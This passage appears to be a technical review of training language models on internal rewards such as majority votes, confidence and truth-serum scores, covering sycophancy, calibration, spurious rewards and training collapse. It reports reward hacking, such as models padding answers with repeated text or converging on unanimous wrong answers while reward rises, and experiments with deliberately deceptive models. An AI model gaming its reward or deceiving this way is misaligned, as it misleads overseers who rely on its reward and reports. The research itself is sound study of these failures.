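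In *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) used the truth serum as a reward to reduce a language model's sycophancy, the tendency to adopt a user's stated view. They showed the model a true-or-false question with a user's opinion, sampled 64 responses, and treated each one as a respondent. Each response contained an answer and a prediction of how many people would say "true". Before training, SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, changed 23% of its answers when a user voiced an opinion. After training, it changed 4%, and its accuracy when a user voiced an opinion rose from 80% to 93%. Training on the correct answers instead reduced the changed answers to 5% and raised accuracy to 97%.

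These results only partly carried over to other models. On the same test, the method made little difference to three of the four others tested, and Mytsyk and colleagues chose which version of the fourth to report by looking at its accuracy. All five models held their positions longer in multi-turn conversations, but the improvement was statistically significant for only three. When the researchers removed the prediction score, SmolLM3 gave the same answer to everything. Rewarding only the prediction score worked nearly as well as the full reward, which their theory can't explain.

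The 64 responses also differ greatly from responses by 64 people because they come from one model with one set of parameters, so variation among them may reflect random sampling rather than private knowledge. Mytsyk and colleagues say the reward favours whatever the model's knowledge best supports, and would preserve an error in that knowledge. On the voting claim, the reward might stop the model from siding with each user in turn, but the model could still take the same side every time.

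Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, compare answers from several models instead. A separate model, called the expert, estimates the probability of one model's answer $A_t$, first without help and then after reading another model's answer $A_s$. The author of $A_s$ earns

$$\log P(A_t \mid A_s) - \log P(A_t).$$

If reading $A_s$ raises the probability of $A_t$ from 0.2 to 0.4, the score is 0.69. ICM also looks for answers that predict one another, but it compares labels for different claims, while this method compares several models' answers to the same question. If the participants share the same initial beliefs, honesty is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any participant a higher reward. Qiu and colleagues also prove an approximate version of this result for participants with different beliefs, provided there are enough participants and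 experts.

In a test of the method, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had been fine-tuned on deceptive answers recovered most of its lost accuracy after it was trained to prefer high-scoring answers to low-scoring ones. The expert had only 135 million parameters, yet its scores worked better for training than ratings from a 7-billion-parameter judge. The scores came from a group of four models, one of them instructed to deceive. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones once at least half of the group was deceptive. A smaller expert was more resistant to this.

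The scores also correlated much more strongly with accuracy in science, technology and mathematics (0.66) than in the humanities (0.02). Qiu and colleagues suggest this is because participants' initial beliefs differ less in scientific subjects. If so, the method will be weakest on questions like compulsory voting, where people start from different values.

More basically, the truth serum is a poor fit for the claim that voting should be compulsory. Prelec designed it for opinions and tastes, where an honest answer is one that matches what the person thinks. It can therefore make a survey of people more honest, and a developer could use that survey for distribution matching. Applying it to a model's responses assumes that the model has an opinion to report. Even if the model has one, reporting it honestly gives no reason to accept the claim.

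### Saying that a question is unsettled

A model asked about compulsory voting could also set out the main arguments without choosing a side. Sorensen and colleagues' *Roadmap* calls this *Overton pluralism*, after the Overton window, the range of political ideas the public considers acceptable. The paper defines an answer as correct if people can verify it conclusively or the overwhelming majority agrees with it, and as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive or a significant part of the population agrees with it. An Overton-pluralistic response includes every reasonable answer.

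To find the reasonable answers to a question, the *Roadmap* suggests surveying people, grouping similar responses, and polling again to ask which ones people consider reasonable. A developer could then train a model to write responses that cover them all. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single small model to present several perspectives, whereas an earlier system needed separate models for different communities and another to summarise their answers.

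Teaching a model to respond this way is easier than teaching it when to do so. Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer, $-c$ for a wrong one and 0 for saying that the question is unsettled. A model whose answer has a probability $p$ of being correct should answer only if

$$p - c(1-p) > 0, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > \frac{c}{1+c}.$$

With $c = 3$, the model should answer when it is more than 75% likely to be correct. With $c = 0$, as under the usual reward, it should always guess. This may help explain why, according to Damani and colleagues, AbstentionBench, a test of whether models decline unanswerable questions, found that training models to reason often made them worse at declining. But a positive $c$ only helps if the training program can identify wrong answers, so this reward also needs reference answers.

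Disagreement among a model's own samples is a poor guide to whether a question has a true answer, because it reflects how the model behaves. A weak model could split 60/40 between two answers to 417 × 38 + 256. If a developer used that split as a sign that the question is unsettled, the model would learn to call ordinary arithmetic controversial. After training on majority votes, the same model might say "true" to a claim about compulsory voting 99% of the time and treat that question as settled.

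Disagreement among people is more relevant, but it has a similar weakness. If 40% of the public believe a medical myth, the *Roadmap*'s definition could count the myth as reasonable, and the model would present it beside the established finding. Sorensen and colleagues recognise this danger, known as false balance. They suggest that the model state how much support or certainty each answer has, but note that current models struggle to do this. Polling experts would help with the myth, but there is no comparable group of experts on whether voting should be compulsory.

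Existing text may offer the best starting point. Arithmetic textbooks state answers, while articles on compulsory voting usually describe a dispute, so a pretrained model may already represent the difference between settled and disputed questions. A developer could ask it to label questions as "settled" or "disputed" and use a method such as ICM to find the most coherent set of labels. Nobody appears to have tested this, and the labels could reflect tone more than substance, since people also write about settled questions as though they were controversial. Checking for this would require at least a small set of human-labelled questions. The human labellers might agree on how to label the origin of life, but moral realists and their opponents could mean different things by calling a claim about compulsory voting "disputed".

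## Whether the gains show that confidence tracks correctness

Researchers who train models on votes or confidence usually report higher test scores, and many conclude that models tend to be more confident or more consistent when they are right. Sceptics think the scores may rise only because the model has learned to put its answer where the grading program can find it, or because it is recalling test problems from its pretraining data.

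### Direct measurements of confidence

A researcher can check whether confidence tracks correctness without further training, by comparing a model's confidence with its accuracy. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) reports that Anthropic's large pretrained models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions when the questions were suitably formatted.

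Preference tuning weakened the match between confidence and correctness. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives a calibration error of 0.007 for the pretrained model on part of MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and 0.074 after post-training. Kadavath and colleagues largely restored the calibration of their own tuned model by raising its temperature, which flattens all its probabilities. Tuning had apparently changed the model's overall confidence more than its ranking of answers.

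Later results on reasoning models are mixed. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon et al., 2025) tested how well six reasoning models' stated confidence matched their accuracy on six datasets, and found them better calibrated than their non-reasoning counterparts in 33 of 36 comparisons. But the models that Damani and colleagues trained with the usual right-or-wrong reward were poorly calibrated, so a model can reason at length and still be badly overconfident.

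All of these figures compare confidence across questions, whereas GRPO compares responses to the same question. Suppose a model gets easy sums right 90% of the time and hard ones 30% of the time, and reports those percentages as its confidence whatever answer it gives. The model is perfectly calibrated, but every response to a given sum would earn the same confidence reward, so every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing. A useful reward has to score right responses above wrong ones to the same question.

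Confidence can still help a developer choose which labels to keep, but how much it helps depends on the task. Shrivastava and colleagues examined the most confident quarter of a base model's true-or-false judgements. These were much more accurate than average on TruthfulQA, but only slightly more accurate on GSM8K and Alpaca.

### Errors that models share

A vote among different models can correct mistakes that a vote among samples from one model would miss, but only if the models make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one leaderboard's data, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

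Suppose five models each judge 80% of true-or-false claims correctly. If their errors are independent, the majority is right 94% of the time, and only about one unanimous verdict in a thousand is wrong. Now suppose that half of each model's errors fall on claims that all five get wrong. The majority is then right 89% of the time, and adding more models that share these errors cannot raise that above 90%. The error rate rises most for unanimous verdicts, which look the most reliable, and one in six of them is now wrong.

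### Random and deliberately wrong rewards

When training on votes raises a score, a useful control is to repeat the training with a reward that contains no information. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) ran this control by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on a large set of mathematics problems for 300 steps, changing only the reward between runs. Before training, the model's accuracy on MATH-500 was 49.4%.

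| Reward | What earned a 1 | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Reference answers | The correct answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | The starting model's most common answer among 64 | 27.1 |
| Wrong labels | A majority answer known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Format | Any answer placed in a box | 13.8 |

Rewards assigned by coin toss also raised scores, though they contain no information about the answers, so the 27.1-point gain from voting isn't enough to show that votes track correctness. Subtracting the coin-toss gain leaves 5.7 points to attribute to the votes, although the two effects may not simply add.

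The result depended heavily on the model. General-purpose Qwen2.5 models also improved with wrong labels, but Llama and OLMo models mostly stayed the same or got worse with the uninformative rewards. OLMo2-7B made clear gains only with reference answers. Shao and colleagues also ran TTRL, the majority-vote method of Zuo and colleagues, on ten models. It consistently improved the Qwen models but, with few exceptions, had no effect on the others.

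Much of the gain came from the model writing Python code more often. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B already wrote code in 65% of its responses, although it could not run the code and had to make up the output. It was right in 60.9% of the responses with code and 28.0% of those without. Training with random rewards raised the share with code to over 95%. On average across the rewards, 58% of the improvement came from problems on which the model switched from ordinary language to code.

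An intervention supports this account. Forcing each response to begin with a sentence proposing to use Python raised the Qwen model's accuracy from 49.4% to 64.4% without any training. The same sentence lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%. But code can't be the whole explanation, because training on wrong labels still raised the Qwen model's MATH-500 score when the reward also penalised code.

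### Why noise could raise a score

Random rewards have an average advantage of zero, so one would expect the model to wander aimlessly. Shao and colleagues blame a safety device in GRPO called clipping, which they put forward as the explanation in the revised version of their paper. Let $\rho$ be a token's new probability divided by its old one. For a token with advantage $A$, GRPO maximises

$$\min\big(\rho A,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,A\big),$$

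where the clip function holds $\rho$ between the two limits. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the objective stops rewarding an increase once a token's probability has grown by 20%, and stops rewarding a decrease once it has fallen by 20%. A token with a probability of 0.02 can reach either limit. A token with a probability of 0.85 can only reach the lower one, because growing by 20% would take it above 1. Random pushes therefore tend to favour tokens that were already common, and with them established habits such as writing code.

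Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute this. In their repeated runs with the same model, accuracy often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it. They also calculate that the unclipped part of the objective is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. This calculation is a weaker argument than the repeated runs, because the unclipped part averages out to about zero under random rewards, and a small but steady bias from clipping could still matter over hundreds of steps.

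Chen and colleagues' own explanation is that strong models lose less from random rewards. If $n_c$ of the $G$ responses to a prompt are correct, accurate rewards would give those responses a combined advantage, before scaling, of $n_c(1 - n_c/G)$. Chen and colleagues prove that coin-toss rewards remove, on average, $n_c(G-n_c)/G$ of this advantage. The two expressions are equal, so on average nothing remains to push the model towards correct answers. Both are 3 when 12 of 16 responses are correct, and also when only 4 are, so the formula doesn't distinguish a strong model from a weak one. It can help explain why some training curves are steadier than others, but not why they rise.

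Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suggest that the gains come from memory instead. They gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and let them continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of the problem word for word in 54.6% of cases, and its continuation contained the right answer in 53.6%. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a newer test, the Qwen model completed none of the problems word for word.

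The results on contest problems fit this explanation. In the same test, the Qwen model completed 20% of the problems from AIME 2024 but none from AIME 2025. In Shao and colleagues' experiments, random and wrong rewards each added 10.2 points on AIME 2024. On AIME 2025, which postdates the models' training data, the rewards other than reference answers changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so 4.5 points is little more than one problem.

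Wu and colleagues also built a test that no model could have seen, using a program to generate long arithmetic expressions. Only correct rewards led to steady improvement. Random rewards made training unstable, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined the model's arithmetic. This is strong evidence that random rewards don't teach mathematics, but it doesn't establish that memory caused the earlier gains. Long decimal arithmetic differs from contest problems in many ways, and a habit that helps with one may not help with the other.

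Chen and colleagues argue that memorization can't fully explain the gains, because random rewards also helped a Llama model that had learned from the outputs of a stronger reasoning model. Its MATH-500 accuracy rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps of training without clipping, which then became unstable. But they acknowledge that both the original Llama and its teacher show signs of earlier exposure to MATH-500. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that uninformative rewards helped a Llama model on two of its reasoning tasks, so the effect seems to depend on how well a model's existing abilities fit the task. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces the effect to particular layers of Qwen models, but it treats questions that went from wrong to right during training as leaked, which assumes the disputed claim that the gains come from memorization.

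Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, tested the role of earlier learning more directly. In their first experiments, majority voting gave lasting gains only to Qwen models specialised in mathematics. They then trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama base model on about 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and fine-tuned it on worked reasoning. After that, majority voting improved the Llama model substantially, but it did not when the fine-tuning used the same problems with the reasoning removed. The voting stage used no reference answers, but the fine-tuning stage did, because the researchers kept only reasoning that ended in a correct answer.

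Another experiment replaced some of the reference answers with the model's own most common wrong answer. On mathematics and science, Qwen models kept their gains with up to 70% of the labels corrupted, while Llama models got worse at 50%. A good score after majority-vote training is therefore poor evidence of how many of the votes were right.

### Answer format and opening words

*No Free Lunch* gives the clearest evidence that format can explain an early gain. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B with a confidence reward, then sorted the model's MATH-500 responses by whether the answer was correct and whether it was in the required format.

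| Training steps | Right answer, right format | Right answer, wrong format | All right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 260 | 31 | 291 |
| 20 | 288 | 1 | 289 |
| 40 | 261 | 0 | 261 |

Under a grader that requires the format, the model's score would rise by 28 problems in the first 20 steps, even though the model actually got two fewer right. (*No Free Lunch* gives the last total as 235, but the cells in its table add up to 261.) The model had been writing long, hesitant responses that often didn't end in a boxed answer, and training made it finish them.

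A better prompt can produce gains of a similar size. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) put one problem and the model's own solution into the prompt of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which raised the model's MATH-500 score from 51.0% to 75.4% without training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu object that many papers, including Shao and colleagues', measure their gains from a baseline that is too low. They say a method credited with improving reasoning should at least beat prompting with a few worked examples.

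Some gains exceed what a reward for format alone produces. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on problems the model wrote itself, with majority-vote rewards. Accuracy rose from 79% to about 94% on multiplication and from 44% to 55–60% on linear equations. A format reward did significantly worse. Prabhudesai and colleagues' confidence reward also beat a format reward.

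Even these results could reflect a general change in how the model works. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) fixed the first two tokens of every response and let the model write the rest. For Olmo-3-7B, the first token was a full stop with two line breaks, and the second was "Okay". This raised the model's MATH-500 accuracy from 42% to 78%. A version trained by reinforcement learning scored 75%.

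"Okay" opens 83% of the synthetic reasoning examples in a late stage of Olmo's training data, so a model that has just written it tends to carry on reasoning, even though the word contains no information about the particular problem. The researchers retrained the model on a smaller dataset with every "okay" changed to "chicken". Beginning with "Chicken" then gave 37.2% accuracy, up from 2.4% with the unedited data and close to the 38.3% that "Okay" gave.

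Reinforcement learning made the same opening more likely. When the untrained Olmo model continued from an opening written by the trained one, it was about as accurate as the trained model. This undermines a common argument for internal rewards, that votes can replace reference answers because a model trained on votes can match one trained on reference answers. If the model trained on reference answers improved mainly by changing how it begins, the two could match without either learning much about which answers are right.

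The same experiment gives agreement some support. Wang and colleagues chose the opening without using reference answers. They took 20 likely openings, sampled 16 responses to each of 30 problems with every opening, and picked the opening whose final answers agreed most. For Olmo, the chosen opening's accuracy was within 1.1 points of the best of 500 openings. Agreement therefore did track accuracy, but it identified a way of working that suited the whole subject. Picking one opening out of 20 takes at most $\log_2 20 \approx 4.3$ bits of information, far less than it would take to specify the correct answers to 500 problems. Agreement could reliably identify the better opening and still favor the wrong answer on a problem where the model always makes the same mistake.

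### ICM against simpler methods

The evidence for ICM, which searches for labels that predict one another, has a similar weakness. ICM performed nearly as well as training on correct labels in its original experiments, but Shrivastava and colleagues nearly matched it on some of the same datasets with methods that don't use mutual predictability.

One method was to put examples with random labels in the prompt. On Alpaca, one such example brought a base model within a percentage point of its accuracy with correctly labelled examples. On GSM8K, four such examples added about 10 points, and accuracy levelled off at about 61%, compared with 68% for correct labels. Random labels can show a model what the task looks like and which words to answer with, but not which answers are true.

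Another method had the model label each item separately, removed contradictions among the labels, and fine-tuned the model on the result. This worked almost as well as fine-tuning on correct labels for GSM8K and Alpaca, but not for TruthfulQA.

The TruthfulQA result has a separate problem. According to Shrivastava and colleagues, the consistency check grouped two answers to a question whenever they had the same ground-truth label. This is stronger than a rule against calling two different answers true, and it uses information from the answer key. If a model recognises one answer as obviously false, the check can reveal the correct labels for others it is unsure about. They say some of ICM's performance on this dataset might come from this leak.

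They also tried to reproduce ICM with the published code and settings that its developers confirmed. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the search had labelled all 256 examples. On the author-gender task, accuracy peaked at about 65% and drifted down to 60%. They didn't report the peaks as results, because a developer without labels wouldn't know when to stop the search. Other researchers told them of similar trouble. The failed runs suggest that the method is fragile, though they don't prove that the original results were wrong.

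With larger training sets, true labels did better than the substitutes. GSM8K and Alpaca have over ten times as many labelled examples as the ICM experiments used. Fine-tuning on all the correct labels added about 10 points, but most of the simple unsupervised methods gained nothing from the extra data, and some fell to 50–55% accuracy within one or two passes. Shrivastava and colleagues didn't run ICM at this size, partly because the computation it needs grows with the square of the number of examples. From a few thousand labels, a model may mostly learn what the task is, and random labels work nearly as well for that. It evidently learned something from the additional correct labels that it couldn't learn from its own judgements.

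### Models as judges of quality

For a short story or a research plan, a confidence reward would need the model's probabilities to track quality, and there is reason to doubt that they do. Any language model tuned on pairs of preferred and rejected responses defines an *implicit reward*,

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

which is high when tuning has made a response more likely. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, compared this with an explicit reward, for which a small extra layer turns the model's hidden state into a score. Both kinds used the same starting models, preferences and loss. The implicit reward was usually less accurate when the researchers paraphrased or translated the responses, although it did as well or better on mathematics and code.

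They attribute this to the wording. Two sentences with the same meaning tend to produce similar hidden states, so an explicit reward that learns to favour one will usually favour the other. An implicit reward depends on the particular tokens, so training it to prefer "the brothers sold the boat" may leave the score of "they found a buyer for it" unchanged, or even lower it.

Razin and colleagues also show that a model's likelihood can identify correct answers the model cannot write, which rules out that inability as the reason likelihood is a poor judge. They trained implicit rewards to recognise routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. The rewards scored the correct route higher in 99.3% of unseen pairs, although the underlying models never wrote a correct route. In theory, an implicit reward can score every correct response at least $\delta$ above every wrong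 one while the probability of writing a correct response grows by a factor of no more than $e^{\delta/\beta}$. With $\delta = \beta$, that probability might rise from one in a billion to 2.7 in a billion.

Unlike these rewards, the raw log-probabilities used as confidence rewards have not been trained on people's preferences, so they probably depend on wording at least as much.

A developer can instead ask a model directly which of two pieces of work is better. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested this with 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. Experienced researchers scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The test included only preferences they felt strongly about. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of pairs. Baig and colleagues estimate that another experienced researcher would agree on 77%.

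With 92 pairs, a score of 60% has a standard error of about five points, so even the best result is only about two standard errors above guessing. One reader of *TASTE* objected that people and models both had too little basis for their judgments, since the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal and the model wrote little and couldn't search the web. The researchers' preferences are also only informed opinion, and nobody yet knows which proposals would have worked.

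*IdeaScientist* (2026) reports a more favourable result. Two experts scored 50 machine-written research proposals, and their scores correlated at 0.56. The three best model judges correlated at 0.51 to 0.59 with the experts' average, which the paper treats as comparable. But an average is easier to predict than one person's scores, because some individual quirks cancel out. A third expert who agreed with each of the two as well as they agreed with each other would correlate at 0.63 with their average. The models were therefore somewhat worse than an expert, but much better than chance. The two studies don't contradict each other, because they used different proposals and scoring methods. But a developer couldn't assume that a model's judgement of research is good enough to train on.

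### An experiment that could separate the causes

A decisive test would need to rule out format and habit as explanations before training begins. Researchers could start with a model whose training data are public, such as Olmo, find its best prompt and opening words, and use them in every training run. The test problems would have to be new, and hard enough that training with reference answers still produces a clear gain. That gain cannot be assumed, because Wang and colleagues found that further training on MATH added little once the opening was fixed.

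From there, the researchers could train copies of the model with four rewards:

1. Reference answers.
2. Majority votes.
3. Shuffled votes, in which each group contains the same number of 1s and 0s as under majority voting, but a program hands them out at random.
4. A reward for format alone.

Right answers would count wherever they appear in a response. Shuffling the votes keeps the size of the advantages but breaks their connection with the answers, so if real votes outperformed shuffled ones, the difference would have to come from information in the votes.

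That information could still be about what is familiar, which a further experiment could test. Researchers could edit a model's training data and retrain it, as in the "chicken" experiment, but this time to plant a false rule. For instance, they could rewrite some of the worked additions without carrying, so that 15,846 + 256 comes to 15,092. They could then vary the share of rewritten examples to find when the model's majority answer to 417 × 38 + 256 switches from 16,102 to 15,092. If it switches as soon as the false examples outnumber the true ones, the votes reflect familiarity. If the correct answer stays in the majority well beyond that point, because the rest of what the model has learned about arithmetic contradicts the planted rule, the votes reflect knowledge that a count of the examples would miss.

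## What happens when training on internal rewards continues

Early gains from using votes or confidence as rewards may disappear if training continues. He et al. studied this by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, on DAPO-17k, a set of about 17,000 math problems. One run rewarded correct answers, and another rewarded the most common answer among eight responses. Neither used a KL penalty. They measured accuracy on three sets of contest problems (AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023), averaging over 32 attempts at each problem.

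At first, the majority-vote run matched or beat the run with reference answers. Then it entered *collapse*, the stage at which the internal reward keeps rising while accuracy falls. The responses to each problem agreed more and more, but increasingly on wrong answers. A developer watching only the reward would not notice the problem. If all eight attempts at 417 × 38 + 256 end in the wrong answer 16,112, they all get the full reward, and a model that gave unanimous wrong answers to all 17,000 problems would have a perfect score.

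To find out whether better tuning would prevent this, the researchers varied four settings.

| Setting | Value | Result for majority voting |
|---|---|---|
| Responses per problem | 32 | Collapse within 180 steps |
| | 16 | Collapse within 220 steps |
| | 8 or fewer | Stable for one pass through the data |
| Problems per update | 1 | Collapse within 20 steps |
| | 64 | The most stable |
| Sampling temperature | 0.6 or 0.8 | Fast, unstable sharpening |
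| | 1.2 | Later decline, lower peak accuracy |
| KL penalty | $\beta = 0.005$ | Collapse about 40 steps later |

Even when they combined the most stable settings, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data. They conclude that the limit is probably fundamental.

Two of these comparisons are weaker than they look. Each step covers 64 problems, so a run with one problem per update makes 1,280 updates in 20 steps, more than the most stable run made before it collapsed. He et al. attribute the difference to rewards earned by an older version of the policy, but the number of updates could also explain it. The KL penalty was also very weak. By the formula for the optimal policy, $\beta = 0.005$ allows training to multiply the odds of the majority answer by $e^{200}$, which is no limit in practice. A much stronger penalty would hold back both the collapse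 and the early gain.

### How each reward fails

The same study compared five internal rewards, with settings tuned separately for each. Each reward failed in a way that follows from its formula. Suppose a model writes three responses to the sum, all giving the majority answer. Response A works through the sum in 200 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9. Response B gives only the answer, in 10 tokens, also with a probability of 0.9 each. Response C is A followed by 800 tokens of repeated text, each with a probability of 0.999.

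| Response | Sequence probability | Mean log-probability | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: full working | 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ | −0.105 | 1 |
| B: bare answer | 0.35 | −0.105 | 1 |
| C: working plus repetition | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | −0.022 | 1 |

Under sequence probability, the bare answer receives a reward about 500 million times as large as the full working does, and the model trained on this reward became confident and far too brief. Under mean log-probability, repetition gets the highest reward because a model can predict repeated text almost perfectly. Models trained on this reward or on token entropy, which is also an average over tokens, padded their responses with repeated text. To prevent overly brief responses, He and colleagues suggest dividing by length, but dividing log-probability by length gives mean log-probability, the reward that led to the padding.

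Majority voting and self-certainty declined more slowly, and neither collapsed within one pass through the data. A vote depends only on the final answer, so shortening or padding a response doesn't raise the reward. Self-certainty depends mostly on tokens the model would almost never write, so a model can raise it without changing its responses much. This may be why the reward was stable but brought little improvement. With a KL penalty, self-certainty didn't collapse in these tests, which is an exception to the paper's claim that every internal reward eventually does.

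### Training on one problem at a time

To see what happens to individual answers, the researchers trained the model separately on each of 25 problems from MATH-500, for 100 rounds, with mean log-probability as the reward. The model's greedy answer, the one it reaches by always picking the most probable next token, changed from wrong to right in two runs and from right to wrong in one. In the other 22 runs, the model just became more certain of the answer it already had.

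The outcome depended on whether the highest-reward response was usually correct. It was usually correct on the two problems that improved, even though the greedy answer started out wrong. On the problem that got worse, the highest-reward response kept switching between right and wrong.

Training on one problem could still help with another. The researchers chose six problems on which the highest-reward response was mostly wrong, trained the model on each separately, and tested it on two others. Its answers to both went from wrong to right. But these were the two problems that had also improved when the model trained on them directly, so it was already close to answering them correctly. Almost any training that made it more decisive might have been enough.

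### Why small datasets were safer

Whether training collapsed depended on the number of training problems. He et al. trained on sets of 32 to 16,384 problems from DAPO-17k. Every run lasted 600 steps with 32 problems per step, so the smallest run used each problem 600 times and the largest used each about once. Runs on 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, while those on 512 or more collapsed. Across three random seeds, none of the 32-problem runs collapsed and all of the 512-problem runs did.

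They suggest that a model trained on few problems memorises isolated answers without changing how it works in general. Their evidence is that the KL divergence from the starting model reached only 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice that with 512. A factor of two seems too small to explain why one kind of run collapses and the other doesn't.

One extreme test trained a model on 32 problems for which its majority answer was nearly always wrong. One or two votes were correct in the early steps, and none were after 100 steps. Accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 rose anyway. Since almost none of the votes were correct, the gain probably came from general changes in how the model formatted its answers or worked through problems, like those that random rewards can produce.

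Test-time training on internal rewards, as in TTRL, can still collapse. He et al. conclude that it is safe, and their own run on the 40 problems of AMC 2023 improved accuracy there and on AIME 2024 without collapsing. But *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* reports a counterexample, in which Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct trained on AIME 2025, which has only 30 problems. Nearly all of the model's majority answers were wrong. Agreement approached 100% and accuracy fell to zero.

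The two results are compatible because He et al. measured accuracy on *other* problems after training on the 32 badly answered ones. A small run can preserve that accuracy and still make the model certain of wrong answers to the questions it trained on. In test-time training, those are the questions the developer wants answered, so small runs are safe there only if the model's majority answers are often right to begin with.

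### How many problems can collapse together

The convergence theorem can't explain the effect of dataset size because it treats each question in isolation. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* attributes the effect to the parameters that questions share. Suppose one update happens to make the model slightly more likely to end any response with "2". On problems where the vote is close, "2" now wins a little more often, so the next update favours it further. Eventually the model may answer "2" to every question, making every vote unanimous.

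The paper's simplified model has $N$ problems with two possible answers each. Let $z_i$ be the log-odds that the policy gives the first answer to problem $i$, and write

$$z_i = u_i + \lambda v.$$

Here $u_i$ belongs to that problem alone, $v$ is a parameter that all the problems share, and $\lambda$ is how strongly $v$ affects each one. With three responses per problem and a majority-vote reward, the average push on a problem that gets the first answer with probability $p$ is

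$$F = p(1-p)(2p-1).$$

The push is positive when $p$ is above one half and negative when it is below, so each problem moves towards its own majority answer. With a step size of $\eta$, the log-odds change at the rate

$$\dot z_i = \underbrace{\frac{\eta}{N} F(z_i)}_{\text{own push}} + \underbrace{\eta \lambda^2 \langle F \rangle}_{\text{shared push}},$$

where $\langle F \rangle$ is the average push over all problems. A problem's own push shrinks as $N$ grows, because the training program visits that problem less often. The shared push doesn't shrink, because every problem contributes to it.

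If half of the problems lean each way, the average push is zero. But sampling noise soon tilts the balance, and the tilt grows as long as most problems are undecided, which here means that $p$ lies between 0.21 and 0.79. This creates a race. If each problem settles on its own answer first, the tilt dies away. If the tilt grows large enough before then, it drags every problem to the same answer. More problems mean slower settling and more time for the tilt to grow, which gives a critical number of problems:

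$$N_c \approx \frac{2.6}{\lambda^2 \ln(F^*/F_0)}.$$

$F_0$ is the size of the initial push, $F^* = 0.096$ is its largest possible value, and the 2.6 comes from simulations. With $\lambda = 0.1$ and an initial probability of 62% for each problem's preferred answer, the formula gives a threshold of about 510 problems. In simulations, the threshold was 536. With more problems than that, accuracy fell from 80% to 50% as the reward approached 1. When the initial probability was raised to 75%, the simulated threshold rose to 8,740, so a more confident starting model could safely train on many more problems.

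The paper also tested the idea on a small Transformer, the type of network that language models use. The task was to decide whether the first three of six digits had a larger sum than the last three. The network collapsed more often when the training set contained more problems. Another version was built so that swapping the two halves of the input always reversed the output, which removed any tendency to favour one answer everywhere. That version never collapsed, but collapse returned when a shared bias was added back. This is good causal evidence for the mechanism in that network.

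Collapse was harder to predict. Forecasts based on measurements of the untrained network were right in 71% of cases, no better than always predicting collapse. One confident network collapsed in 17 of 42 runs, although its predicted risk under the theory was essentially zero. A bonus for varied answers across the batch stopped the network from giving the same answer every time, but accuracy still fell to chance because the network learned another rule unrelated to the sums.

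The theory also fits some of the language-model results poorly. It predicts that more responses per problem will raise the threshold and that a higher sampling temperature will make collapse more likely, but He et al. saw faster collapse with more responses and slower collapse at a higher temperature. Nobody has yet measured the shared push in a pretrained language model.

There is evidence that language models end up repeating one answer. In *Don't Peek at the Answer*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 7,500 MATH problems, using majority votes and similar rewards, and counted the different final answers in each batch. The count fell rapidly as accuracy collapsed, until the model gave the same final answer across whole batches of different problems.

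This also helps reconcile collapse with the work of Wilson and colleagues, who argue that wrong votes cancel out across a batch. In five models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, they found that majority votes and reference answers pushed the parameters in the same direction, within measurement error, after correcting for sampling noise. At the start of training, the errors from wrong votes were 30 to 60 times less aligned with one another than the updates from reference answers were. They were still poorly aligned after 10 and 20 steps, long before the collapses in the longer runs. A growing tendency to answer "2" would be a shared error, which, according to their theory, a larger batch can't remove.

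*When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) supports this sequence. In its experiments, pseudo-label accuracy fell steadily before performance dropped sharply. When the researchers left out the wrong pseudo-labels, training stayed stable. So collapse seems to require wrong labels, even if a model can tolerate many of them early on.

### Other models and subjects

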